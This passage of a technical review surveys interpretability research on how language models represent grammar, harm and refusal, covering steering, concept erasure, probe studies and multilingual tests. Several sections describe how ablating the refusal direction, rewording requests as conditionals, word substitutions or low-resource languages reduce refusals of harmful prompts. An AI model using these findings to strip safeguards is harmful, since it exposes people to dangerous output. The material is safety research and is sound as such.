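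Those figures describe only the probes. In a separate test of the model's own output, the researchers increased the activation of a single feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change tense, number or gender in the translation, and it seldom changed the other properties. For some concepts, however, one feature was too weak, and some translations became nonsense. The researchers usually had to set features well above their natural range. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the translation, so the gap between reading a property and using it also exists for single features.

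Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found the opposite mismatch in Pythia-70m, a small model. Turning up one feature at the end of sentences with a certain kind of relative clause reliably produced plural verbs. But in ordinary runs on those sentences, the feature's strength did not depend on whether the subject was singular or plural, so the model was not using it to choose the verb. Because steering alone could not show this, they also require a feature's strength in ordinary runs to separate singular from plural sentences.

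They had trouble with the slope approximation as well. A search by slopes found three features that mark plural nouns in simple sentences, but only one of them when the noun was in an embedded clause. Full-sized patches then showed that the other two also worked in embedded clauses. Across the experiments, plural features influenced the verb more than singular ones, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

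### Erasing a property from every layer

Concept erasure removes a property instead of giving it a different value. Belrose and colleagues set out the standard method in *LEACE* (2023), starting from a theorem: no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activations if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. Erasing part of speech therefore requires moving the activations until nouns, verbs and all other classes have identical averages. Among the linear ways of doing this (with a constant shift allowed), LEACE makes the smallest average change:

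h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ).

- μ is the mean activation over all the examples.
- W is a whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their entries no longer correlate.
- P keeps only the part of a whitened activation that correlates with the labels. Formally, it projects onto the columns of WΣ, where Σ is the covariance between activations and labels.
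- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the rescaling.

The formula centres and whitens the activation, picks out the part related to the property, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

With two classes, LEACE subtracts a multiple of the difference in means, as the removal formula for the refusal direction does, but it calculates the multiple differently. Suppose activations have two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 2, and the covariance between them is 1. Singular and plural nouns differ only in the average of the first entry. Ordinary removal sets that entry to zero, which turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE sets it to half the second entry, which turns (3, 2) into (1, 2). Half the second entry is the best linear prediction of the first, and its average is the same for singular and plural nouns. The mean squared change is 1.5 with LEACE and 2 with ordinary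 removal, so LEACE preserves more of the other information.

Erasing at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so Belrose and colleagues worked through the layers in order and fit the formula again at each one. They erased part of speech from seven models this way, fitting on about 4 million tokens and testing on another 4 million. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions from every layer. The table gives results for four of the models in bits per byte (the logarithm of perplexity), where higher values mean worse prediction.

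| Model | Unchanged | Random subspace removed | Part of speech erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

Removing the information that linear probes can use to tell parts of speech apart raised LLaMA 7B's perplexity per byte from about 1.6 to 3.3, while removing a random subspace had no measurable effect. This shows that these models depend on that information.

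It is harder to say how much the models depend on word classes. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone takes 2.66 bits per byte on the Pythia data, and both Pythia models in the table did worse than that after erasure. A model that had lost only the word classes should still get some help from context, so the erasure probably damaged other information too. The result also depends on the erasure method. An older technique that ignores correlations between entries raised LLaMA 7B to 3.24 bits, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to damage to other features. The random subspace is also a weak control, since most random directions carry little that a model needs. Erasing another meaningful property of similar size would be a fairer comparison.

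In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used LEACE on narrower properties. They trained small models to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, while in the test sentences such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The whole model translated 47.0% of the test sentences correctly, while a subset of its weights, found by pruning, translated 91.4% correctly.

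Erasing all phrase boundaries reduced this subnetwork's performance almost to zero. Erasing only the boundaries around modified indirect objects did much less harm, so the subnetwork must also have had a way to handle these sentences without that piece of syntax. The same happened in models trained to convert sentences into logical formulas. Erasing all the dependency links between words again destroyed almost all performance on the formulas, but not on translation.

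Kumon and Yanaka also tested whether erasing phrase boundaries removed word meanings. A linear probe on the subnetwork could translate every content word in 87.9% of sentences before the erasure and 83.8% after it, so erasing syntax left most of the vocabulary intact, at least in these small models.

### Steering tense and aspect in whole sentences

Agreement experiments usually test a single next word. Changing the grammar of a whole reply without changing its meaning is harder. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, which predates *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered tense and aspect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Aspect marks an event as completed, ongoing or repeated, as in the difference between "she has driven" and "she is driving".

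The researchers computed a direction for each tense and aspect from 1,543 labelled sentences. They then added the target direction at one layer, at the last position, before the model produced each token. They tested this on three tasks, which were writing any sentence, repeating a given sentence, and rewriting a sentence in another tense or aspect. An output counted as a success if a probe detected the intended tense or aspect and the text had not become repetitive or lost its verb.

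When the models wrote freely, steering tense succeeded 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. Aspect was harder to steer, at 66% and 51%. When the models had to repeat or rewrite a sentence, the best result for any combination was 73% and the worst was 18%. The researchers used the best layer and strength they found for each case, so a single fixed setting would do worse. The best strengths ranged from 5 to 25 in Llama and from 100 to 250 in Qwen, probably because Qwen's activations are larger.

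Steering often changed the topic as well. Llama wrote about a sunset over the ocean when asked for any sentence, but about a 25-year-old vegetarian when also steered towards the present tense. The researchers compared steered and unsteered outputs using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that is highest for identical texts. The average was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for rewriting. The first figure isn't very informative, because a model asked for any sentence has no set meaning to preserve. Repetition is a better test, since a clean intervention would change only the verb. In one case, the model was asked to repeat "He has thought about this" while being steered towards the past tense, and it wrote "He had not thought about anything else", which changes the meaning as well as the tense.

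When the researchers steered only at the token before the verb, "It is snowing" became "It was snowing". When they steered throughout the sentence, the model's output began "It was a day". This comparison covers only a few sentences, but it suggests that some of the change in meaning comes from steering at tokens where the grammatical change doesn't require it.

### Where grammar is readable and how cleanly it changes

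Linear methods can read part of speech, number, gender, tense, aspect and much of a sentence's tree structure. Klerings and colleagues could read tense and aspect from the embedding layer, before any attention, with F1 scores above 90% (F1 combines a classifier's precision with the share of cases it finds). Words such as "was" and "will" indicate much of the answer by themselves. Deeper layers helped most with combinations of tense and aspect, which English often spreads over several words, as in "has been driving".

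The layer where a probe reads a property best may not be the layer where the property most affects the model's predictions. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. The predictions changed only slightly until layer 8 and worsened most at layer 11 of 12, whereas probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. Boguraev and colleagues found that the effective layer also depends on the position in the sentence: swaps at the early words worked in the early layers, and swaps at the last word worked in the late ones. An experiment that tests only one layer or position can therefore miss an effect.

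Grammatical number comes closest to a property that researchers can change on its own. In one attention head of pythia-1b, swapping the output along a single direction had about as much effect as swapping the whole output, and the rest of the output had little effect. But even number isn't fully separate from other properties. In the multilingual SAEs, the sets of features for two grammatical values overlapped by 13.9% on average, but by 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, which many languages express in the same word ending. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a plural feature that seemed to respond specifically to human nouns such as "children", so changing it would alter meaning as well as grammar.

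Klerings and colleagues found that the directions for tense and aspect were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.02, but steering still changed what sentences were about. Two grammatical directions can be at right angles to each other and still overlap with some of the thousands of directions that carry topic and meaning.

None of these experiments covers grammatical mood, the property that matters most for refusal. Mood may well be harder to isolate than number. "Prune the roses" and "Do you prune the roses?" differ in word order, in whether they have a subject, and in what the speaker wants. Researchers who steer an imperative feature and then count refusals therefore have to check that the feature normally varies with mood and that steering leaves the apparent request unchanged.

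## Whether models recognise harm independently of wording

A model that refuses a harmful command but answers the same request when it is phrased as a conditional may have failed to detect the harm in the conditional, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers need a signal in the activations that tracks harm rather than refusal. The two are hard to separate because models refuse most harmful prompts.

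### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction by contrasting harmful prompts, nearly all of which the model refuses, with harmless prompts that it answers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's closing markers. At each position, they found the centres of the refused harmful prompts and the answered harmless prompts, then checked which centre the added prompts were closer to.

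At the end of the instruction, prompts grouped by whether they were harmful. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay closer to the other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that it refused lay closer to the harmless ones. At the end of the template, prompts grouped by whether the model refused them. Both positions come after the whole request, so the difference can't come from the words available at each.

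Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1. But adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that their effects differ. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judges the request harmful should say "Certainly", while a model pushed towards the language of refusal should say "No".

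| Request | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The first row is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No" without it. The second row is more informative. Zhao and colleagues report that adding the direction to a harmful request changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the model denies that the request is harmful. If the direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer would have stayed "Certainly".

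A later replication had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered along a harm direction and reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result disappeared in a stricter test that matched the size of the steering and compared it with a random direction. The separation of the two directions has been more consistent, with a cosine of 0.16 between them in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, found that signs of harm could already be detectable in a model's earlier layers, yet running or skipping a single later layer still changed whether the reply was safe.

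A separate harm signal could stay steady when the wording changes, even if refusal does not. Zhao and colleagues found that for some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low but the activations at the end of the instruction were still close to those of harmful prompts. A detector they built from the harm signal caught 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Their detector still missed a quarter of these prompts, so the harm signal is not fully independent of wording either.

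### A probe trained only on commands

Klerings and colleagues tested the effect of grammar directly with their centroid probe, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. They computed these averages from 70% of the prompts in JBB-Behaviors, all phrased as commands. They then tested the probe on the remaining 30%, first as commands and then in each of the seven other forms. Because all the training prompts were commands, the probe could not have learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts by grammatical mood.

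In the three models shown in detail, the probe was about 70% accurate on both the held-out commands and the other forms, where chance is 50%. Other models showed similar trends. The probe therefore kept working on forms it had not been fitted to, although the harmful-compliance rate varied widely between forms. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise the harm and that something else prevents the refusal.

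The result rules out a complete failure of recognition, but a partial failure is harder to exclude. Thirty per cent of 200 prompts is 60, so the standard error for each form in a single split is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or about 6 percentage points. Repeating the split and using the same prompts in every form both reduce this noise, but a loss of a few points could still go unnoticed.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the harm scores fall. Suppose the probe correctly labels 75% of harmful commands and 65% of harmless ones, an accuracy of 70%. If all scores are slightly lower for conditionals, it might correctly label 60% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones, which is still 70%. Gemma-2 2B's refusals changed in this way, as it refused fewer harmful and fewer harmless requests when they were conditionals. Average scores for harmful and harmless prompts in each form would show whether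 the harm signal shifts too.

The probe's accuracy of 70% evidently understates how much information about harm models of this kind have. The task is hard because the harmless prompts in JBB-Behaviors share their topics with the harmful ones, yet Gemma-2 2B's own refusals under greedy decoding correctly sort 87.5% of the commands and 84% of the conditionals. Perhaps the probe misses some of the information because it averages over every token and layer, while Zhao and colleagues found the clearest grouping by harm at one position. The information it misses might vary more with grammatical form than the information it detects.

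Another possible and simpler explanation for the steady accuracy is that the probe responds only to suspicious vocabulary. Turning a command into a conditional changes the grammar but keeps most of the nouns and verbs, so such a probe would transfer between the eight forms just as well as one that responded to harm.

### Probes that learn phrasing and vocabulary

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that most harm probes learn such surface patterns. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation, usually in the last layer, to separate standard sets of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

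On other datasets, the probes did far worse than guessing. When trained on harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, they correctly classified at most 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and at most 15.2% of those in AdvBench. Random guessing would get about half right. A probe that labels nearly all of these prompts harmless has probably learned to rely on a feature they share with the harmless training examples. That feature could plausibly be grammatical mood, since the harmful training examples were questions, the harmless ones were instructions, and AdvBench consists mostly of instructions.

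Three further studies looked for the patterns that the probes had learned. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on counts of words and short phrases instead of activations. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so a classifier can separate these datasets by their wording, without a language model.

In the second study, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocuous and kept the grammar and length. A probe that detects harm should label these cleaned prompts harmless, but the probe did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and datasets. The paper reports this as a fall in accuracy of 63 to 91 points, but it is comparing two different measures. The original accuracy covers harmful and harmless prompts together, while the later figure is the share of cleaned prompts labelled harmless.

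The third study tested phrasing and vocabulary separately. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless, so the original phrasing had caused most of the errors. The probes also labelled as harmful 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words in innocent senses, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instruction patterns and trigger words.

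The cleaning was somewhat rough. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sounded like the original words, and one of the examples in those instructions was close to nonsense. Some cleaned prompts may therefore have been odd enough to confuse any classifier. Paraphrasing may have changed the vocabulary as well as the sentence structure. Neither problem seems large enough to explain errors on most of the cleaned prompts but so few of the paraphrases.

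### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies gave their probes different things to learn. The simplified model from the first section, in which harm adds a vector a to the activation and form adds a vector b at right angles to it, shows how much this matters. Let b now stand for the phrasing typical of the harmful datasets. In the study by Wang and colleagues, nearly all harmful training prompts had this phrasing and few harmless ones did, so the difference in means is roughly

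d = a + b.

Measured along d, a harmless training prompt scores 0 and a harmful one scores |a|² + |b|². A classifier with its boundary halfway between them labels a prompt harmful if it scores more than (|a|² + |b|²) / 2. A cleaned prompt has the phrasing without the harm, so it scores |b|² and is labelled harmful whenever |b| is greater than |a|. If |a| = 1 and |b| = 2, for example, harmful prompts score 5, cleaned prompts score 4 and the boundary is 2.5. Paraphrasing a cleaned prompt removes b as well, so the score returns to 0. The classifiers that Wang and colleagues used set their boundaries in other ways, but they could also rely on both harm and phrasing.

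Klerings and colleagues trained only on commands, so their difference in means is approximately a. As this predicts, accuracy was lower, because the large, easy cue was gone, and was similar in every grammatical form. The errors on cleaned prompts show that phrasing influenced probes trained with that contrast more than harm did, but not that the activations lack information about harm.

Wang and colleagues find that the models have information about whether a prompt is harmful. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets correctly. The models had no training examples from which to learn the quirks of these datasets. But the paper does not report this test on the cleaned prompts, so it does not show whether the models' own judgments also depend on phrasing.

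Other studies trained or tested probes on closely matched prompts and got very different results. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). In English, its logistic probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 1.000 when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca and 0.997 when separating XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. The paper also cites work by Schwarz in which a difference-in-means probe fell from at least 0.996 on unrelated prompts to between 0.59 and 0.69 on pairs matched in topic and surface form.

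Part of the gap may come from the training. Balani and Panda trained their probe on the difficult contrast itself, which favours any cue that works there, and a logistic probe has more freedom than a difference in means. The high score does not prove that the probe detects only harm. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.534 on XSTest, but the researchers did not report the same check for vocabulary. A word-count classifier would also be a useful control for Klerings and colleagues. If it too reached 70% in all eight grammatical forms, the steady accuracy would be little evidence that the models recognise harm beyond vocabulary.

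### What refusal uses in matched requests

Even a model that represents harm accurately may use only part of that information when it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson studied this with pairs of requests that have nearly the same surface form but differ in whether the task is acceptable, including 42 pairs for OLMo-3-7B, the study's main model. A difference in the refusal signal within a pair must therefore come mainly from the content or from the few words that express it.

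The experiment swapped activations between the two requests of a pair and measured, just before the reply, how far the swap moved the refusal signal and a second signal that tracks whether the model is about to approve or disapprove. Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the swap to a set of moral directions, computed from texts with and without moral content. The table shows how much of the full swap's effect the restricted swap produces as directions are added to the set.

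| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

In OLMo-3, adding moral directions keeps increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levels off after three. Swapping a single harm direction reproduces 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral directions together. About three quarters of the effect on refusal comes from outside the moral directions. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and to make little use of the model's wider moral information.

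Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 reduced refusals from 25% to zero but hardly changed its accuracy on moral judgments, which was 75% before and 73% after.

The main comparison is uncertain, though. The 95% interval for a related measure of the gap between judgment and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so 42 pairs are too few to rule out a gap of zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a graded test, which makes it an unusual model for a study of refusal.

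The pattern differs in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while a single harm direction reproduced 0.59. Removing the model's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, a much larger drop than removing random directions caused. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell between the two patterns, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion.

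A narrow harm signal could make refusal more sensitive to grammatical form. If refusal depends on one cue, a rewording that weakens that cue can prevent the refusal even though the model's other information about the request is unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson did not vary the grammar of the requests, so it is an open question whether a narrow harm signal makes OLMo-3's refusals more sensitive to grammar than Llama's.

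### Translation as an extreme change of form

Translation replaces nearly every word of a request but aims to keep its content, so a probe can't rely on shared vocabulary. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether a refusal direction from one language works in others. Removing the English direction nearly eliminated refusal in 13 other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai transferred almost as well.

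The model already refused reliably in those source languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, for which much less training text exists. Before any intervention, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Compliance that starts at 92% has little room to rise, so Ivanova measured the share of the remaining room that an intervention closed:

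Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before),

where c is the compliance rate. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English to 93%, a Δ of about 0.93. Removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to 5.9%, a Δ of 0.01, and had no measurable effect of the intended kind even on Bashkir prompts. This is not very surprising. The model answers most harmful prompts in Bashkir, so a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts in that language contains little refusal to extract.

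Transfer of this kind shows that languages share a mechanism for refusal, but not whether they also share a representation of harm. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested this in three models and 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in languages with plentiful text to 43.9% in those with the least. Yet a harmfulness direction taken from the languages with plentiful text still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most of the other languages, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. Harmful prompts scored lower on this direction in languages with little text, and strengthening the direction restored many refusals. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger refusal.

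They compared harmful prompts with ordinary instructions, a kind of contrast that Wang and colleagues criticise. Balani and Panda therefore trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, once with ordinary harmless prompts and once with difficult harmless prompts from XSTest. The table gives AUROC for some of the languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, difficult harmless prompts | Aya-Expanse-8B, difficult harmless prompts |
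|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

Recognition appears to survive translation into every language on the easy test, but on the difficult one it falls sharply in Swahili and Telugu and is close to chance in Amharic. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same on this check, but AUROC dropped by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

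This check could miss mistranslations of double meanings in English, which many of XSTest's safe prompts depend on. If a translator renders "kill a process" with the word for killing a living thing, the safe prompt becomes strange or alarming in the new language, but the word still translates back to "kill". Such errors may well be more common in languages for which translation systems have little data, and they would lower the AUROC even if the model understood every prompt.

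The probes also had no training examples in the target languages. A low AUROC in Amharic therefore shows only that the English probe does not work there. Amharic prompts could still carry the harm information along another direction or in another layer. Ivanova found something similar for refusal, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30 but closer to it at around layers 35 to 40. Languages with more text seem likely to share a harm direction. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of one multilingual model, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages had cosine similarities of about 0.90 in a middle layer. A probe trained on difficult contrasts in Amharic, with prompts written by native speakers, would show whether the information is missing or stored differently.

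Failure to recognise harm is thus a plausible explanation for the low refusal rates in languages such as Amharic, but a much less likely one for English conditionals. A probe trained on commands works equally well on these conditionals, and the model still sorts 84% of the requests correctly. The lower harm scores that Aziz and colleagues found suggest that a conditional may move both harmful and harmless requests towards the side on which the model answers, while leaving the two distinguishable.

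## What the extracted refusal direction contains besides harm

A conditional could lower the measured refusal signal without affecting the model's decision. This can happen when the harmful and harmless prompts used to extract the refusal direction differ in grammar as well as in harm.

### How an imbalance in grammar enters the direction

In the simplified model from the first section, harm adds a vector a to the activation and the command form adds a vector b. Let u be the part common to all prompts, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of commands among the harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful prompts then average u + a + p₁b and the harmless ones u + p₀b, so the difference in means is

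d = a + (p₁ − p₀) b.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, list the prompts they used to compute a refusal direction for Gemma-2 9B. Seven of the ten harmful prompts and two of the ten neutral ones are commands, and the rest are questions. The difference in the share of commands, p₁ − p₀, is therefore 0.5, so the direction includes half of b.

The sizes of a and b in that model are unknown, but invented numbers show what the imbalance could do. Let a = (12, 0) and b = (0, 10). Then d = (12, 5), which has length 13, and r = (12/13, 5/13). Harm raises the refusal signal by a · r = 144/13 ≈ 11.1, and the command form raises it by b · r = 50/13 ≈ 3.8, about a third as much. The form has this effect even though the cosine between r and the pure harm vector is 12/13 ≈ 0.92, which most researchers would read as near-identity.

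Matched pairs remove the unwanted term. If every harmful prompt has a harmless partner in the same mood, the difference within a pair is

(u + a + m b) − (u + m b) = a,

where m is 1 for a pair of commands and 0 for a pair in any other form. In the example, r becomes (1, 0) and the command form no longer changes the signal. Drawing both sets from sources with the same share of commands is less reliable, because p₁ and p₀ then agree only on average. With 32 prompts in each set, half of them commands on average, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of √(0.25/32 + 0.25/32) ≈ 0.13. With ten prompts in each, it is 0.22.

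If commands and questions still differ after matching, the difference comes from how the model represents them, not from the choice of prompts. Suppose b is (3, 10) instead of (0, 10). The matched direction is still (1, 0), but a command now raises the signal by 3 because the model represents the command form partly along its harm direction.

Form and harm may also interact. If harm adds a vector a in both commands and questions, and an extra vector c only in commands, then the direction computed from commands alone is a + c, while the one computed from questions alone is a. Comparing the two directions would reveal this interaction.

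Any other property that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as length, topic or vocabulary, enters the extracted direction in the same way. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) turns a refusal direction into a lexicon. Word substitutions lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 20 percentage points in five Qwen3.5 models. Even very close matching does not guarantee that a vector isolates one trait. Li and colleagues computed vectors for traits such as openness from almost identical prompts, and these vectors still overlapped with the refusal direction.

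### The prompt sets in common use

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al.) samples 128 harmful prompts from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. It prints five examples from each set, and four of the five are commands in both cases. This is only weak evidence that the sets are balanced in grammatical form, because a set with 50% commands would produce at least four in a random sample of five about 19% of the time. No one appears to have published a count of grammatical moods in these sets. Later studies often draw on the same collections, so they could share an imbalance that comparing their results would not reveal.

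JBB-Behaviors, the set Klerings and colleagues started from, contains only commands, so it is balanced for grammatical mood (p₁ = p₀ = 1) and b cancels. Arditi and colleagues used its harmful half only to test their direction, and a test with only commands can't show whether the direction responds to mood.

Filtering can unbalance a collection that started with the same mix of grammatical forms in its harmful and harmless sets. Researchers often keep only the harmful prompts that the model refuses and the harmless prompts that it answers. If grammar affects refusal, this removes different forms from the two sets. For example, suppose each set starts with 100 commands and 100 conditionals, and every harmful request that the model did not answer counts as refused. Based on the greedy-decoding counts for Gemma-2 2B, the harmful set would keep all 100 commands and 76 conditionals, while the harmless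 set would keep 75 commands and 92 conditionals. Commands would then make up 57% of the harmful set and 45% of the harmless set, a difference of 12 percentage points caused by filtering alone. Researchers would therefore need to match the prompts by grammatical form after filtering.

Joad and colleagues filtered in this way when they computed eleven directions, one for each category of request that a model might decline. They also used a language model to sort their prompts into 18 subject areas. The largest area covered 12% of the prompts, and every category drew on many areas, so topic alone can't explain why the directions differ. They report no similar check for grammar, and some of the differences could come from categories having different proportions of commands and questions.

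### The style of the refusal

Just before the reply begins, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction, the activation also reflects what the model is about to write. If a coming refusal adds a vector g, and the model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and few of the harmless ones, then approximately

d = a + (p₁ − p₀) b + g.

Matching the grammar of the prompts removes b but not g, because g belongs to the reply. The eleven directions suggest that g includes how the model refuses as well as its decision to refuse.

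Joad and colleagues compared refusal directions for different categories of request, including harmful requests, incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests that treated the model as a person. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosines between directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise explains little of the variation between categories.

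The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The steered models replied to 25 harmful requests that they had refused without steering, and another language model classified the reason given in each reply. The table shows six of the directions, with the share of replies in the most common class in brackets.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused by Gemma (%) | Main reason, Gemma | Main reason, Llama | Main reason, Qwen |
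|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests treating the model as a person | 100 | Ability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 | Ability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Ability (84%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92 | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Requests for professional advice | 100 | Safety (100%) | Safety (88%) | Safety (100%) |
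| General safety prompts | 100 | Safety (100%) | Safety (80%) | Safety (100%) |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 98 | Safety (60%) | Safety (84%) | Safety (100%) |

In Gemma, the reason given for a refusal largely matches the type of request the direction was extracted from. For example, steering along the "incomplete requests" direction makes the model respond that it doesn't understand a request it would normally call harmful. The pattern is weaker in the other two models, where the direction extracted from requests that treat the model as a person leads mostly to safety refusals.

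The nearly equal refusal rates are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because at the strength used in the table Gemma also refused at least 93% of harmless requests, which left the directions little room to differ. At less than a third of that strength, it refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions' behaviour becomes nearly identical at high strength.

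The study also rewrote the prompts used to build a direction, keeping their subject but inviting a different kind of refusal. When safety prompts were rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, the rebuilt direction produced 26 ability-based refusals out of 50, up from 6. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two other rewrites had no measurable effect. The one large change suggests that the direction reflects the reason for refusing more than the topic. But rewriting can also change a prompt's grammar, and the study does not report whether it did.

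Khindkar and Povarova used the same ten prompts throughout, all asking Gemma-2 9B about its own instructions, and changed only the steering. The model usually declined by describing itself as a language model. They added the direction computed from harmful versus neutral prompts at layer 20 and counted matches with 22 patterns of safety language, including "harmful" and "illegal". Matches per 100 tokens rose from 2.55 without steering to 3.95, 7.11, 9.50 and 10.37 as they increased the steering strength. Random vectors of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still declined more than 80% of the time.

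The effect appeared in all ten replies at full strength, and the median rose more than the mean, from 1.02 to 11.32. However, the list of patterns includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide". In a related test without steering, 35% of the replies to such prompts were deflections rather than formal refusals. Some of the increase may therefore come from formal refusals replacing deflections, a limitation that Khindkar and Povarova partly acknowledge.

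The samples were also small, with ten prompts per category to compute the directions and ten to test them. Both models came from the Gemma-2 family. In the 2B version, the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37 at the best setting, but text quality broke down at most other settings. The reverse experiment used harmful requests and added the direction computed from questions about the model. This raised self-describing language only from 0.21 to 2.75.

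Steering with SAE features selected from the same contrast also made the model refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions. In one reply, to a question about learning Spanish, the model called language learning "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Steering with random features produced no refusals in 150 trials.

This evidence concerns the style of the model's output, so it does not show that the refusal direction encodes the grammar of the user's request, including its mood. The steering experiment used the same prompts at every strength, so input grammar could not have caused the change in style. A direction could also respond strongly to commands without affecting how the model phrases a refusal.

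Some feature labels suggest that the refusal direction also reflects the form of the input. Among the 15 features most associated with harmful prompts in the Gemma-2 9B study, only three directly concern harm, while four concern the organisation of text. At layer 9, the leading features include one for "step-by-step guides", which is closer to instructional register than to harm. Joad and colleagues list seven features that recur across their refusal data, and one has a label that refers to "imperatives". But a feature for disallowed commands may respond to their content rather than their imperative form.

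### Separating a vector into its parts

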